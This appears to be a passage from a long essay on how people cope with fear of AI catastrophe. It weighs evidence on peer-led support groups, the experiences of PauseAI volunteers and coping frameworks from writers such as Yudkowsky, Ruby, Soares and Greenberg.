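Over twelve weeks, participants' mental health burden fell by about half a standard deviation in each cohort, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized change. Positive mental health rose by somewhat more than that, and productivity by somewhat less. On a 24-point depression questionnaire, the 2025 cohort's average fell from 8.6 to 6.2, with both scores in the range that clinicians call mild. Anxiety, the more relevant complaint here, also fell in all three cohorts, but the drop was statistically significant only in 2025.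 Average attendance was between 81 and 90 percent.

There was no control group. People tend to sign up for programmes like this when they feel worse than usual, and many would have felt better twelve weeks later anyway. Rethink Wellbeing knew this and planned a randomised trial for 2024. The trial it registered, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, let participants choose between versions of the programme and gave all of them some version. It also excluded people in acute crisis. The organisation now states that its figures aren't causal estimates.

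Its publicity is less careful in places. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* reports a gain equivalent to eight extra working hours a week for the 2024 group, but only 2.7 of those were additional hours worked. The rest is participants' sense that they had become more productive, converted into hours. Of the 59 people who started that year, the analysis left out eight who dropped out and three who skipped the final survey. People who leave a programme are often the ones it isn't helping.

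The 2024 comparison offers a little evidence on whether the company of people who understand is what helps. Fifty-seven people chose the standard small groups, and 43 chose a reduced version, which the trial's registration describes as three sessions instead of nine, in groups of up to 30. If most of the benefit came from a small circle of well-matched peers, the reduced version should have produced clearly worse results. People attended it less consistently, but Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in mental health or productivity at week 12. Because the sample was small and participants chose which version to join, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

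### Trials of peer-led groups for other problems

Stronger evidence for peer-led therapy comes from new mothers. *Peer-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Postpartum Depression* (2021) randomly assigned 73 mothers in Ontario to a waiting list or to nine weeks of group CBT led by women who had recovered from postpartum depression. Depression scores in the treated group fell by an average of 5.4 points on a 30-point scale, and treated mothers were far more likely than those on the waiting list to improve by a meaningful amount. A larger trial, *Online peer‐delivered group cognitive‐behavioral therapy for postpartum depression*, tested the approach online with 183 participants, and HealthDay (2023) reported significant falls in depression and anxiety.

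Results for peer groups in general are weaker. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of group peer support interventions* (Lyons, Cooper and Lloyd-Evans, 2021) found eight randomised trials with 2,131 participants, all with mental health conditions. The groups slightly improved personal recovery, which roughly means living a satisfying life despite the illness, but did not improve symptoms or hope. Among university students, *A systematic review of peer support interventions for student mental health* found that peer-led support groups significantly reduced depression in one of four studies and anxiety in one of three.

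The newest and most favourable review, *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), combined controlled studies of peer support delivered online or by app. It found a moderate reduction in anxiety and a smaller one in depression, and peers working alone did about as well as peers working with professionals. Thirteen of the 29 studies had a high risk of bias. Only five reported on safety, and the harms they recorded included suicide attempts and self-injury, but no deaths caused by the programmes. Volunteers who run groups for frightened people should probably take the lack of safety reporting seriously.

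None of these studies involved people worried about AI. The postpartum trials, which had the clearest results, used leaders who had recovered from the illness. No one worried about AI risk has seen the danger pass, though some have learned to live with the worry and could teach others how. The leaders in those trials also taught a structured course of therapy, so the trials are better evidence for a sound method delivered by trained laypeople than for the value of being understood.

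A direct test of the shared-context view would randomly assign worried people to therapists who had been briefed on AI or to equally good therapists who hadn't. Nobody seems to have run one. The Frontier Therapist Network could run a similar test at little cost if it randomly chose which nominated therapists to train in January and which to train in March, then asked both groups' clients how they were doing before the March training.

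### Coaches with free hours

If people badly need listeners who understand, those listeners should be in demand, but one coach in the effective altruism community has had few enquiries from it. The coach, who has worked professionally for nearly five years and been part of the community for ten, reported in 2026 that perhaps a dozen people from it had ever enquired outside conferences, and fewer than half became clients. An online channel for the community's coaches and therapists had 122 members, and the Mental Health Navigator listed 80 providers. The coach couldn't explain why people who needed help weren't asking for it.

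One coach's diary is weak evidence, especially since the coach admits to not pushing for business. The CBT Lab had the opposite experience, with more than 350 people applying in 2023, when its pilot took 42. Rethink Wellbeing cites a survey from that year in which 74 percent of effective altruists said their needs for mental support were unmet or only partly met, and over 60 percent preferred peer groups.

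Price probably explains much of this. The CBT Lab was cheap or free, while a private coach can cost $200 an hour. Some people want a licensed clinician whom their insurance will pay for, so a coach is no use to them however much the coach knows about AI. The Mental Health Navigator says effective altruists struggle to find therapists because good ones are scarce, don't take the client's insurance or have no room for new clients, which are problems anyone looking for a therapist might have.

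Others may never hear that help is available. A Rethink Wellbeing staff member wrote in 2026 that the organisation's main bottleneck was reaching people who don't read the forums. Bernecker has noticed that some effective altruists don't feel they deserve to look after themselves for their own sake, which is partly why the organisation advertises gains in productivity.

Most people in the field may not want an informed listener very much. In Greenberg's survey, more than twice as many people reported trouble switching off from work as reported loneliness or isolation, and someone who can't stop working at night may not care whether their therapist knows the field. The coach who wrote about epistemic asymmetry argued that the problem is less about persuading people to seek support than about finding support that needs no briefing. But some informed coaches have free hours, which counts against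 that argument. Applications to the CBT Lab show real demand for help, but not how much of it comes from wanting people who understand and how much from wanting something affordable.

### When the listener shares the belief

A listener who already believes that AI may kill everyone will not call the fear irrational, but is less likely to notice when the fear goes beyond what the evidence supports.

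The invitation to the group on PauseAI's Discord server quoted two forecasts. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, and Eliezer Yudkowsky said he tells people they are "walking dead". Nobody can accept both, because a 10 percent chance of dying within twenty years is far from a terminal diagnosis. The rule against debate makes sense for people who came to talk about their feelings and are tired of defending their premises. But it also means someone could arrive believing Hinton and leave believing Yudkowsky without hearing an argument for the change.

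Nobody has measured whether this happens. The nearest figures are about loyalty to effective altruism rather than beliefs about AI. In 2023, more than half of the CBT Lab's participants felt significantly more positive about that community or more committed to it afterward. In 2024, one in five felt more committed to its ideas and none felt less so. For 2025, Rethink Wellbeing reports that 30 percent felt more committed to their work. People who feel better may simply think more kindly of whoever helped them. But Rethink Wellbeing counts keeping people in the movement as a possible benefit, and for some participants the healthiest decision might be to leave. A therapist with no ties to the field would find it easier to say so. In the same discussion about therapists and effective altruism, one person wanted somebody from outside the community to get an outside view.

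But a listener can understand the argument without sharing its conclusion. A therapist could know it well and think the risk is 1 percent, or have no estimate at all. The call for support that helps people anti-catastrophise depends on a listener like this. So does the AI Feelings Circle, more loosely, when it invites people who like AI. The danger is greatest in groups where everyone agrees and the rules forbid questioning the shared view.

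A writer from another safety-critical industry remembers a different kind of group. People responsible for similar hazards at different companies met regularly to work through technical problems and compare their interpretations of what they were seeing. The meetings weren't intended as a support group, but the writer thinks they helped because the members now knew other people who were struggling with the same problem.

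## The view that the remedy is to act together

The people at those meetings came to work on technical problems and found company in the process. Advocacy groups offer something similar to anyone frightened by AI. They encourage people who feel lonely and helpless to join others who are worried and do something about the danger.

PauseAI's *Take action* tells newcomers that few people are aware of AI risks, that "You are now one of them", and that their actions matter more than they think. This is a shrewd appeal to someone like Owen, whose friend laughed at him in August. Being one of the few makes him lonely, and PauseAI presents that as the reason it needs him.

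None of the groups sets out the argument formally, but it seems to rest on four claims:

1. Part of the distress comes from feeling powerless, on top of the danger itself.
2. Doing something about the danger restores some sense of control.
3. Doing it in a group also supplies company.
4. The action has a real chance of making a difference.

The groups' practices match most of this view. Giving each volunteer a job is supposed to restore control, and meetings and evenings in the pub provide company. Training people to lobby politicians is meant to give the effort a real chance of success. That last claim is the weakest, because volunteers can tell within a month whether they feel less alone but may never learn whether a leaflet changed anything.

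No practice addresses the claim about powerlessness, and that claim mostly determines whom the remedy suits. The remedy suits the man who felt less alone after Peter Singer's talk. It suits the woman with the different clock less well, since she could hand out leaflets every weekend and still find her friends' summer plans hard to discuss. It hardly suits the many people in Greenberg's survey who had trouble switching off, because they were already taking action all day.

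PauseAI does link action to control in its growth strategy, but it describes control as leading to action, writing, "When people feel in control, they are more likely to act." Action and a sense of control could each increase the other. But PauseAI offers this as a reason to give volunteers more responsibility so that the movement grows, and doesn't promise that they will feel better.

### Owen signs up

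Suppose Owen finds PauseAI's website while looking for help with the letter to his MP. PauseAI designs every page to steer visitors towards joining, so he is soon filling in a form about where he is from and how he can help. He then gets an invitation to the Discord server, where most of the collaboration happens.

Next, Owen can attend a local social event or an online welcome meeting, which volunteers host every two weeks. PauseAI looks for friendly people to welcome newcomers and asks them for two to five hours a week for at least three months. One of them writes to Owen, may offer him a one-to-one call, and tries to match him with a team. He formally becomes a volunteer once he has found a team and signed an agreement.

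If Owen lives near a chapter, its organiser should also meet him individually. PauseAI wants organisers to use this talk to learn what interests him and why he joined, explain what the group is trying to do, find out what kind of work he wants, and suggest a specific role. He should leave knowing what his job is and what to do next. PauseAI's sample roles include writing to newspapers, speaking at other groups' meetings, arranging meetings with politicians and planning events. Owen has been redrafting a letter for weeks, so the organiser would probably suggest that he write to newspapers.

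The organiser is usually a volunteer too. PauseAI US advertises an unpaid role running a local group for five to ten hours a week.

From then on, Owen goes to a meeting of about an hour, held anywhere from weekly to monthly. Everyone describes what they have done since the last meeting and says what they will do before the next. The organiser may go round the room to give each person a turn, and should stop anyone from dominating. The AI Feelings Circle is similar, except that its members take turns talking about feelings instead of tasks.

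There are also happy hours, potlucks, game nights and film nights. PauseAI tells organisers to end every event with a next step. After a public screening of a documentary about AI risk, for example, they should ask the audience to write to or call their member of Congress straight away. This is probably the best-designed part of the programme for someone who feels helpless, because it gives them something to do after a frightening film. Da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, say in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they want people to leave meetings "more capable and more connected than when they arrived".

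### Friendship as a means

PauseAI concedes that social evenings may have no direct impact, but recommends them because closer bonds between volunteers can make a group "more effective in the long run". It also recommends them to groups that are losing members. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, likewise credits social events with strengthening the sense of community that keeps people involved for months and years. The four goals for Owen's talk with the organiser do not include finding out how he is coping.

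In *Coordination takes a team*, Connor Leahy says he founded Torchbearer Community because good people had no place "to come together to do good work". The group's *Join us* promises that it is "not another meaningless community" of people sharing memes. Its goal is to be a large group focused on solutions to the biggest problems, and "Everything else is secondary." Applicants must read the founding principles and a longer document of commitments, post an application on Discord and wait for a review, which usually takes up to five working days. Those who are accepted will at least meet people who take the subject as seriously as they do.

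Treating friendship as a means to an end doesn't necessarily make it worse. People often become friends while working on something else, and Owen may find it easier to turn up with a job to do than to admit that he is lonely. But members who are too tired to be useful have less reason to attend, and that may be when they most need the others.

Da Rui and Fournes come closest to valuing company for its own sake in a footnote, where they describe local groups as settings where caring about AI risk is ordinary. They add that this is "what both recruits and keeps people".

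People who join a group because they fear extinction may also find that many other members don't share that fear. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes' post, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Someone who went on a London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker hadn't mentioned extinction. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes enjoying the chants about not wanting to die, but its writer thought the event had mostly been about disliking billionaires and expected to regret attending if journalists covered it that way.

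### A weekend away or five minutes a week

PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference, gives volunteers time in each other's company. The first one brought around 60 volunteers from around the world to London in June 2025, according to Miller. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* lists 96 attendees, perhaps because the event ended with a protest that others joined. Volunteers learned about community building and social media, and heard from speakers such as Leahy. Da Rui and Fournes recall that some volunteers had already met politicians by then, while others still felt awkward talking about AI risk even to their families.

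About eighty people from fifteen countries came to the next one, in Brussels in February 2026. One was a software developer who had learned about the danger from podcasts and been welcomed on PauseAI's Discord server. In Brussels the developer met people with the same worry in person for the first time, and had such a good time that they quit their job and have volunteered full time since March. Meeting in person seems to have given the developer something the chat server hadn't. Quitting was also expensive, since PauseAI's own money was then due to run out in October.

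Another volunteer had put AI risk out of mind for about three years. When the volunteer returned to the subject, the anxiety came back more vividly than before. The volunteer credited PauseCon with helping to prevent despair, because the people there were calm and wanted to do something. Inviting friends home, explaining the subject to them and giving everyone time to talk about how they felt also helped.

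PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington in April 2026, with a workshop on lobbying, meetings with congressional staff and a protest at the Capitol. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an account by an attendee who had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and came away full of "hope and pride". The protest was the attendee's first. They saw few signs that it had attracted outside attention, but valued it for giving the participants a shared identity.

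These events last a few days and are for people who already intend to work. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 26* offered free places and accommodation in September to people "willing to commit real time as volunteers". PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 people as having attended. Attendees who live far from any chapter then go back to seeing other volunteers mostly online.

MicroCommit, a website built by Torchbearer Community, requires much less of its users, who spend five to fifteen minutes a week on simple tasks such as sharing a post about AI, reading an expert's article or raising the subject with a friend. PauseAI's *Get Involved* recommends it to people who have only five minutes. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reports more than 1,500 users, 8,500 "requests reviewed" and, together with ControlAI, 140,000 messages sent to lawmakers. If a request is a task that a user looked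 at, the average is about six per user.

MicroCommit removes most of the obstacles to joining. A shy person can use it without attending a meeting, and a parent can do a task while the pasta boils. But it offers very little company. It could give Owen a small sense of control every week but leave him just as lonely, unless he chose the task of talking to a friend and that conversation went better than the one in August.

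### Alone in Phoenix

The fullest account of action relieving fear comes from the volunteer who founded PauseAI's group in Phoenix, Arizona. Over about a year from March 2023, they grew more anxious about extinction. They donated money, helped with projects to expand the AI safety field and volunteered for PauseAI online, but knew they were holding back. One evening they sobbed in the shower, feeling for the first time that the world really was going to end and that they weren't doing enough to stop it. They resolved to do whatever seemed most useful, even if they really didn't want to.

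The volunteer decided to start a local group, although there was nobody else in the state to help. They had social anxiety, and began with leaflets because handing someone a piece of paper would be hard to get wrong. They were terrified and expected people to mock them, but almost everyone was nice and they had fun. This fits da Rui and Fournes' view that many people worry about AI in private.

The volunteer then spoke to politicians. After a single meeting, the state representative Stacey Travers drafted a bill on AI safety and transparency, which she later introduced. Most people get less than that from one meeting. Greg Stanton, who represents the area in Congress, had said at one public meeting that America had to beat China. At a later one, he told the volunteer he was interested in supporting a global treaty. The volunteer believes their own efforts were the main cause of these changes,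 but this is hard to check from outside.

PauseAI Phoenix is no longer just one person. It held its second monthly hangout in July 2025 at an ice cream shop in Scottsdale, with mostly unstructured conversation and no presentation. Its gatherings are fairly small. A local meeting and workshop drew seven people, and the *PauseAI Arizona Webinar* drew 17.

The volunteer now tells others that "Action is the antidote to anxiety", on the grounds that acting lets people affect the problem instead of only being affected by it. But the volunteer had been acting for most of the year in which their anxiety grew. It seems to have eased only after they committed fully and faced strangers in person. If other people are similar, a few minutes of online tasks may not help a badly frightened person much.

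The volunteer was working alone, so the relief did not come from company at first. Strangers were kind, and something the volunteer had dreaded turned out to be bearable. A therapist who treats social anxiety might recognise the method, regardless of what the leaflets were about.

The relief was also incomplete. "These days, I am anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't", the volunteer writes. The anxiety is now about talking to people and preparing presentations rather than the end of the world. That is an improvement, because a presentation is soon over. But someone who gets depressed whenever they stop will find it hard to rest. The volunteer also mentions having done a lot of emotional processing, so campaigning may not be the only reason for the improvement. One account can't show what usually happens, and most studies of whether activism relieves distress are about activism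 for other causes.

The volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon. They are not in despair, though, and keep going because there are still things to do that might improve the odds.

The volunteer's advice to others starts with ordinary mental health care rather than campaigning: using the usual tools for anxiety and grief, and listening to professionals and "the people who love you". Anyone who is in an acute crisis, or whose activism has become unsustainable, should put getting well first. One reason is practical, since volunteers who are destroying themselves are no use to anyone. But the volunteer also tells them that they are part of the humanity the movement wants to save, and that the work will carry on while they recover. This gives exhausted members clearer permission to stop than PauseAI's advice on running a local group does.

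### Two hundred applications a month

In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes reported that PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups and received about 200 volunteer applications a month. Newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, though some chapters had room. Someone who has finally worked up the courage to write could take a slow reply as a sign that yet another person isn't interested.

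Far fewer people do regular work. In Britain, Miller counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who turned up fairly reliably when asked. An older tally by PauseAI lists more than 2,000 members on Discord and more than 100 volunteers. Owen could belong to the Discord for months without speaking to anybody.

Protests have grown too. Before Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK in 2025, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Around 300 joined the London march in February 2026, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives the same estimate for the march's peak. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the existing harms of AI, so the increase overstates how many more people came because they feared extinction. Miller says attendance has doubled about every seven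 months, but when a reader challenged the figure, he said he hadn't meant people to take it seriously as a specific number.

None of this evidence shows who stays involved. PauseAI had no way of tracking participation until it introduced a tool for emailing politicians, and a count of emails doesn't show whether the senders have made any friends. PauseAI accepts that some volunteers will lose interest and advises organisers to keep recruiting replacements. That is sensible for a campaign, but a lonely member might mainly notice that the people they had got to know keep leaving.

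At Humans in Control, paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group hopes this will build lasting relationships. In August 2026, about seven months after its founding, it said it was too early to judge whether volunteers would stay involved, take on real responsibility and keep their teams going without close direction from staff.

No group appears to have published figures on whether its members feel less lonely or anxious than when they joined. PauseAI could find out with little effort by adding a question to its sign-up form and asking everyone again six months later, including those who have left.

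PauseAI's funding is also uncertain. Da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would last only until October 2026, and a later donation was expected to add about two months. If the money ran out, PauseAI planned to go back to being run by volunteers, and its Australian chapter expected to carry on. Owen's monthly meeting would probably be easier to keep going in that case than a free conference in London.

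### The odds of success

PauseAI ultimately wants a binding international treaty, and any one volunteer can do only a little to bring it about. The best argument that such contributions matter is that some politicians say they need public pressure. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's Brussels conference that she agreed with its position but wanted more public support. A little effort can also achieve a lot where nobody else is campaigning. In Tasmania, one volunteer's letter was enough to get an offer of a meeting with an MP.

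Others doubt that a movement is the best way to get results. One supportive commenter pointed out that the American government had banned the AI model Fable without any visible public campaign for it. PauseAI replied that another executive can undo an overnight decision just as quickly. Someone else liked PauseAI's strategy but hadn't donated, because American and Chinese companies are building the most advanced AI and PauseAI works in neither country. PauseAI US, which does work in America, is a separate organisation.

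Even committed volunteers don't expect to win. The Australian director's gut feeling was at first that a treaty had about a 15 percent chance, and the director has since raised that, but to "nowhere near 50%". Miller imagines a future in which protests keep doubling, an AI disaster short of extinction alarms the public, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations. The reader who challenged Miller on the doubling figure put the chance that protests would keep doubling at 50 percent, and the chances of the disaster and the government's response at 10 percent each. Multiplied together, these give 0.5 percent.

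Miller objected that the government would be fairly likely to respond once a disaster had happened, and put the chance of the disaster at 30 percent. If "fairly likely" means one in two, the result is 7.5 percent, fifteen times the earlier estimate. Both figures are guesses, and a volunteer who wanted to feel useful would prefer Miller's. Recruiters have a similar reason to rate small actions highly, and PauseAI calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered".

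Acting may help people feel better even when they think success is unlikely. The Phoenix volunteer expects to lose but is less afraid anyway. Small visible results, such as a stranger taking a leaflet, may be enough. But small efforts can also visibly fail. The Australian volunteer who works in IT automation spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. At the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's staff, the staffer said that AI policy wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised". The Australian chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced member can come to a newcomer's first meeting, talk it over afterwards or go instead.

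In the online discussion where the Phoenix volunteer gave their advice, someone replied that it was better to detach than to try, because only billionaires and people of extraordinary influence could do anything about AI. People this person had known with untreatable illnesses had made their peace and used the time they had left, and the person thought it was crueller to have a disease that is probably fatal but can still be fought. On this view, telling Owen that his actions matter also gives him something to fail at. The Phoenix volunteer was already donating and volunteering on the evening of the breakdown, and cried partly because they thought it wasn't enough.

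## The view that people must change how they carry the belief

More tasks might not have helped the Phoenix volunteer on the evening of the breakdown. Several writers on LessWrong and in effective altruism suggest changing how a person thinks and feels about the danger, without asking them to believe that catastrophe is less likely. They disagree about much else, including whether a frightened person should grieve, cheer up or stop expecting to win.

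### Death with Dignity

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people want. He suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity". A colleague later explained, with his approval, that only the title and one passage about April Fools' Day were jokes.

Yudkowsky was worried about motivation. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, and instead lie in bed depressed or spend a good salary on short-term pleasures.

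His answer was to change what counts as success. He measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of them earns one "bit". Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 67 percent moves the odds from 1:1 to about 2:1, which earns about one bit. Raising it from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 also earns about one bit, although it adds only a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the situation is almost hopeless can therefore still make progress that feels worth having.

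Giving up scores zero on this scale, as does work that can't affect survival. Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a clever plan will work just because everyone dies if it doesn't. He argued that people who make one comfortable assumption like this tend to make more, until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent, and had partly burned himself out. He was now taking some time off and trying to be kinder to himself.

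Some readers were upset. One wrote that, whatever the odds, the slogan felt like giving up, and that they would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. Another said that seeing so many people vote for the post "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". But the post, together with a technical report, persuaded someone else to start working on alignment.

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about strategy but found the phrase demotivating and depressing. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed an expression from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the few cards that could still win the game. Playing to your outs means playing so that you win if one of them turns up.

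The AI researcher Alex Turner objected to basing one's mood on the odds at all. "We do not live in a story", he wrote in a passage collected in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022). He accepted for the sake of argument that the future looked horrible, but questioned whether it followed that he had to be glum. He also thought that aiming for dignity could lead people to make worse plans. If his mother were locked in a vault, he argued, looking for a dignified plan would be different from looking for one that gets her out.

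Ruby (2025), in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, replied that this is true only of people who are bad at making dignified plans. That is right by Yudkowsky's logarithmic definition, under which a plan earns dignity only by making rescue more likely. But few people keep that definition in mind, and if the word "dignity" makes them think of a deathbed, they may well stop looking for a way to rescue anyone. Ruby thought Turner's pep talk sounded like denial. When Ruby's wife had cancer, though, Ruby did many things so as not to look back later and find something untried. She recovered, and Ruby couldn't say whether that attitude was closer to Yudkowsky's or to Turner's.

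### Ruby's two guides

Ruby had written a first response within two weeks of Yudkowsky's post, as impressive new results from AI companies added to the alarm. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) gives six pieces of advice, mostly about slowing down. Ruby tells readers to form their own view of the danger before adopting anyone else's, and to find a way to live with it that keeps them in touch with reality. He also tells them to be gentle with themselves, avoid rash action, accept that they may have nothing to contribute yet, and talk to others before trying anything that can't be undone. He thought it might take someone weeks, months or longer to come to terms with the situation.

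Three years later Ruby stood by this advice but no longer thought it was a full answer. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) compares the belief to having a loved one with a terminal illness and a small, uncertain number of years left, except that everyone else has the illness too. Ruby had expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, and had said so in a 2015 wedding speech, so the grief was for more than an ordinary lifespan. Ruby had since become a parent and did not know whether the child would reach adolescence.

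The method in the guide is Ruby's own version of several established therapies, including acceptance and commitment therapy. People using it try to accept their feelings without accepting the situation that causes them. Ruby uses "Struggling" to mean treating a painful feeling as an emergency to end at once, and "Acceptance" to mean letting it stay and getting on with the day. Thoughts of doom may make a good meal slightly worse, but the meal is still good. Ruby finds that the feelings often recede when left alone. People may also change a feeling by improving the world or correcting a mistaken belief, but not by deceiving themselves or filling every hour with distractions.

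This rule makes it hard to look away, and Ruby has chosen to be "a Looker", someone who probably stares at the danger more than is good for them. One reader thought this sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to keep the belief strong, and suggested spending a few minutes in private making the best case that the risk is close to zero. The reader ranks doom third among their own concerns, after work and family, and doesn't let it move up. Ruby had partly anticipated this criticism, and the guide recommends a form of exposure therapy to people who can't think about anything else.

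The guide also gives reasons to doubt that a person can change their mood without changing the belief. Ruby notes that depression makes every prediction gloomier. Certainty of doom can also be tempting, because uncertainty is hard to bear and bad news hurts less once a person has given up hope. Someone who has spent months grieving for the world may find it hard to lower their estimate of the risk, even when the evidence supports doing so.

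### Mood and urgency

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had argued years earlier that a person's mood need not track the state of the world. In films, a detective looking for a kidnapped child gets grimmer as the danger grows and relaxes only after the rescue. Soares thinks many people copy this, as though they had an internal "grim-o-meter" to keep accurate. But the meter has perhaps twelve settings, too few to reflect a world of billions of people. An accurate one would stay at its maximum for life or swing with economic news from distant countries. Soares thinks people can be deeply determined to change the world and still enjoy a picnic. In his view, they should match their grimness to the task at hand, raising it when the work gets hard and lowering it when they can rest.

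Soares and Ruby would both approve of the picnic, but Ruby would accept some sadness during it because sadness fits the facts, whereas Soares sees no need for feelings to fit the facts. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* (EU stands for expected utility) suggests a position in between. It says bad feelings are useful when they concern something a person can affect, so after very bad news, people should let themselves feel bad and then keep choosing the best available action.

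Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is more worried about what constant alarm does to a campaign. She describes an impulse, which she has felt herself, to keep the danger in mind at all times, as if refusing to live normally were a way of fighting it. When people stop doing this, their allies mistake urgency for seriousness and try to pull them back in. Some people drawn to her group get frustrated with protests, which start small and require a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a video alone in a few days and hope it goes viral, though she expects that to achieve little. Because her strategy needs roughly three to six years, they tell her she isn't taking the problem seriously. She suspects that some of them repeat "three years" to themselves as a promise that the effort will be over by then, one way or the other.

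When someone asked whether this meant giving up on the possibility that AI arrives very soon, Elmore asked whether people were really working on that possibility or just panicking. Her question doesn't cover people who have a sensible plan for the next two years, and she runs an organisation that needs volunteers to stay. Still, three years is far too long for anyone to sprint, so her advice about pace would hold even if the shortest timelines were right. Anna Salamon similarly argues, in a piece summarised by Scammell and DivineMango, that working to exhaustion can make sense in an emergency, but that for most people AI is not the kind of emergency in which burning out now would help.

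### One news story a day

Spencer Greenberg gave the most practical version of this advice in his June interview with 80,000 Hours. A person in constant alarm is ready for drastic action that hardly ever comes, and being in that state is bad for both body and mind. Many people prolong the alarm by checking the news.

Facing frightening news every day does not necessarily toughen people up. Greenberg gives the example of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend checks the weather repeatedly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he has learned only that flying is safe for someone who checks obsessively and finds the weather perfect. Similarly, a person who reads every story about AI never finds out that they could cope without reading it. Greenberg estimates that at least 97 percent of the time, an article only reminds the reader of a danger they already knew about.

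He subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. Someone whose job depends on AI news needs more than that, but can choose a few good sources and ignore the rest. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, pointed out that flying is fairly safe and existential risks are not, but added that following every update doesn't make anyone safer. With one story a day, Owen would still have heard about the Hugging Face attack, and he would have slept instead of reading about message boards at two in the morning.

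Greenberg also compared people who can't stop working to athletes. An Olympic hopeful who cares only about winning still takes days off and varies the training, because training at full speed all the time leads to injury. The comparison suits people who feel guilty about resting for its own sake, but it could also lead them to justify every evening off by the work that rest makes possible. Greenberg warned against this elsewhere in the interview, saying people who have to defend everything as useful end up deceiving themselves about why they have friends.

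He recommends a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns to people who suspect that a therapist wants to talk them out of a justified fear. They imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel, and decide where to set it. Rodriguez said she would turn hers a long way down, but not to zero.

### A pension and a daughter

All these writers claim that people can believe the worst, or something near it, and still live steadily. Decisions about the future test that claim. In early 2023 one writer was waking most mornings with a vague sense of doom and wondering whether to put less money into a pension. The writer suspected that the midwinter dark, an anxious temperament and a lack of secure funding might be contributing to the feeling.

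Owen has a pension too. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before he retires. Each pound he saves has a 70 percent chance of being useful to him. If his employer adds 50p to each pound, he can expect £1.05 of useful savings for every pound he gives up, before any growth or tax relief. If he stopped contributing and the catastrophe never came, he would also be poor in old age, so he should probably keep contributing. If he accepted Yudkowsky's odds, the pension would be nearly worthless to him. His mood doesn't change the calculation, but if he were calmer, he could do it once and not think about it again for a year.

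For people considering children, Scammell and DivineMango quote a writer called Justis, who compares a 2 percent chance of an AI apocalypse with a 1 percent lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and a 14 percent chance of dying of cancer. Parents accept such risks all the time. The argument weakens as the chance of an apocalypse rises, and Scammell and DivineMango suggest it holds only if the chance of near-term doom is below about 40 percent. Even that threshold seems too high, since cancer mostly kills people who have already grown up.

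Ruby became a parent while expecting something much worse. Ruby's wife wrote to their daughter that they couldn't promise her a good world, or one that would last, but hoped to give her a good childhood. A childhood is worth having even if nothing follows it. Ruby calls enjoying things now "harvesting" and preparing for later "sowing". Ruby thinks likely doom is a reason to harvest more, but that the balance depends mostly on what a person needs to flourish. Rodriguez also chose to have a child. She had to grieve the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week because it seemed the most moral thing to do.

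These people seem to manage, but they are a handful of articulate writers describing themselves. Two other sources offer a little support. A member of the climate group Scientist Rebellion reported that activists there had become much better at avoiding burnout, and had found that the kind of hope that drives action doesn't require optimism. *Perpetual Struggle* (2020), a philosophy paper about evils that people cause, argues that an ethic for living without hope of ending them can include resisting them, helping victims and even enjoying oneself. Neither source is about AI, and the paper is about evils that recur, so there is always someone left to help, whereas extinction would leave no one.

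Yudkowsky himself may doubt that most people can do this. Ruby recalls him claiming that he could work hard on a plan he felt had less than a 70 percent chance of success, but that most people could not. Dignity points might avoid this problem, since people can be fairly confident of earning one, but only if they care about the points.

### Acceptance and resignation

Greenberg gave 80,000 Hours the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve the odds a little by doing everything right. He thinks a healthy attitude is to accept fully that death is possible and still do everything that might help. By acceptance he means no longer insisting that this can't be happening. A patient in denial might skip the treatment, or keep having to fight off the thought of dying.

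Acceptance differs from resignation in that a patient who has accepted a diagnosis still takes the medicine. By that test, Yudkowsky was not resigned in 2022, even though he talked of dying. Ruby isn't either, and writes that a good person would not quit and retire to the countryside. Ruby's reason is that there might be a 3 or 5 percent chance that things go well despite everyone's carelessness, and someone should be in a position to use it. This reason to keep going would disappear if Ruby became certain of doom. Greenberg would reply that anyone who is certain is overconfident.

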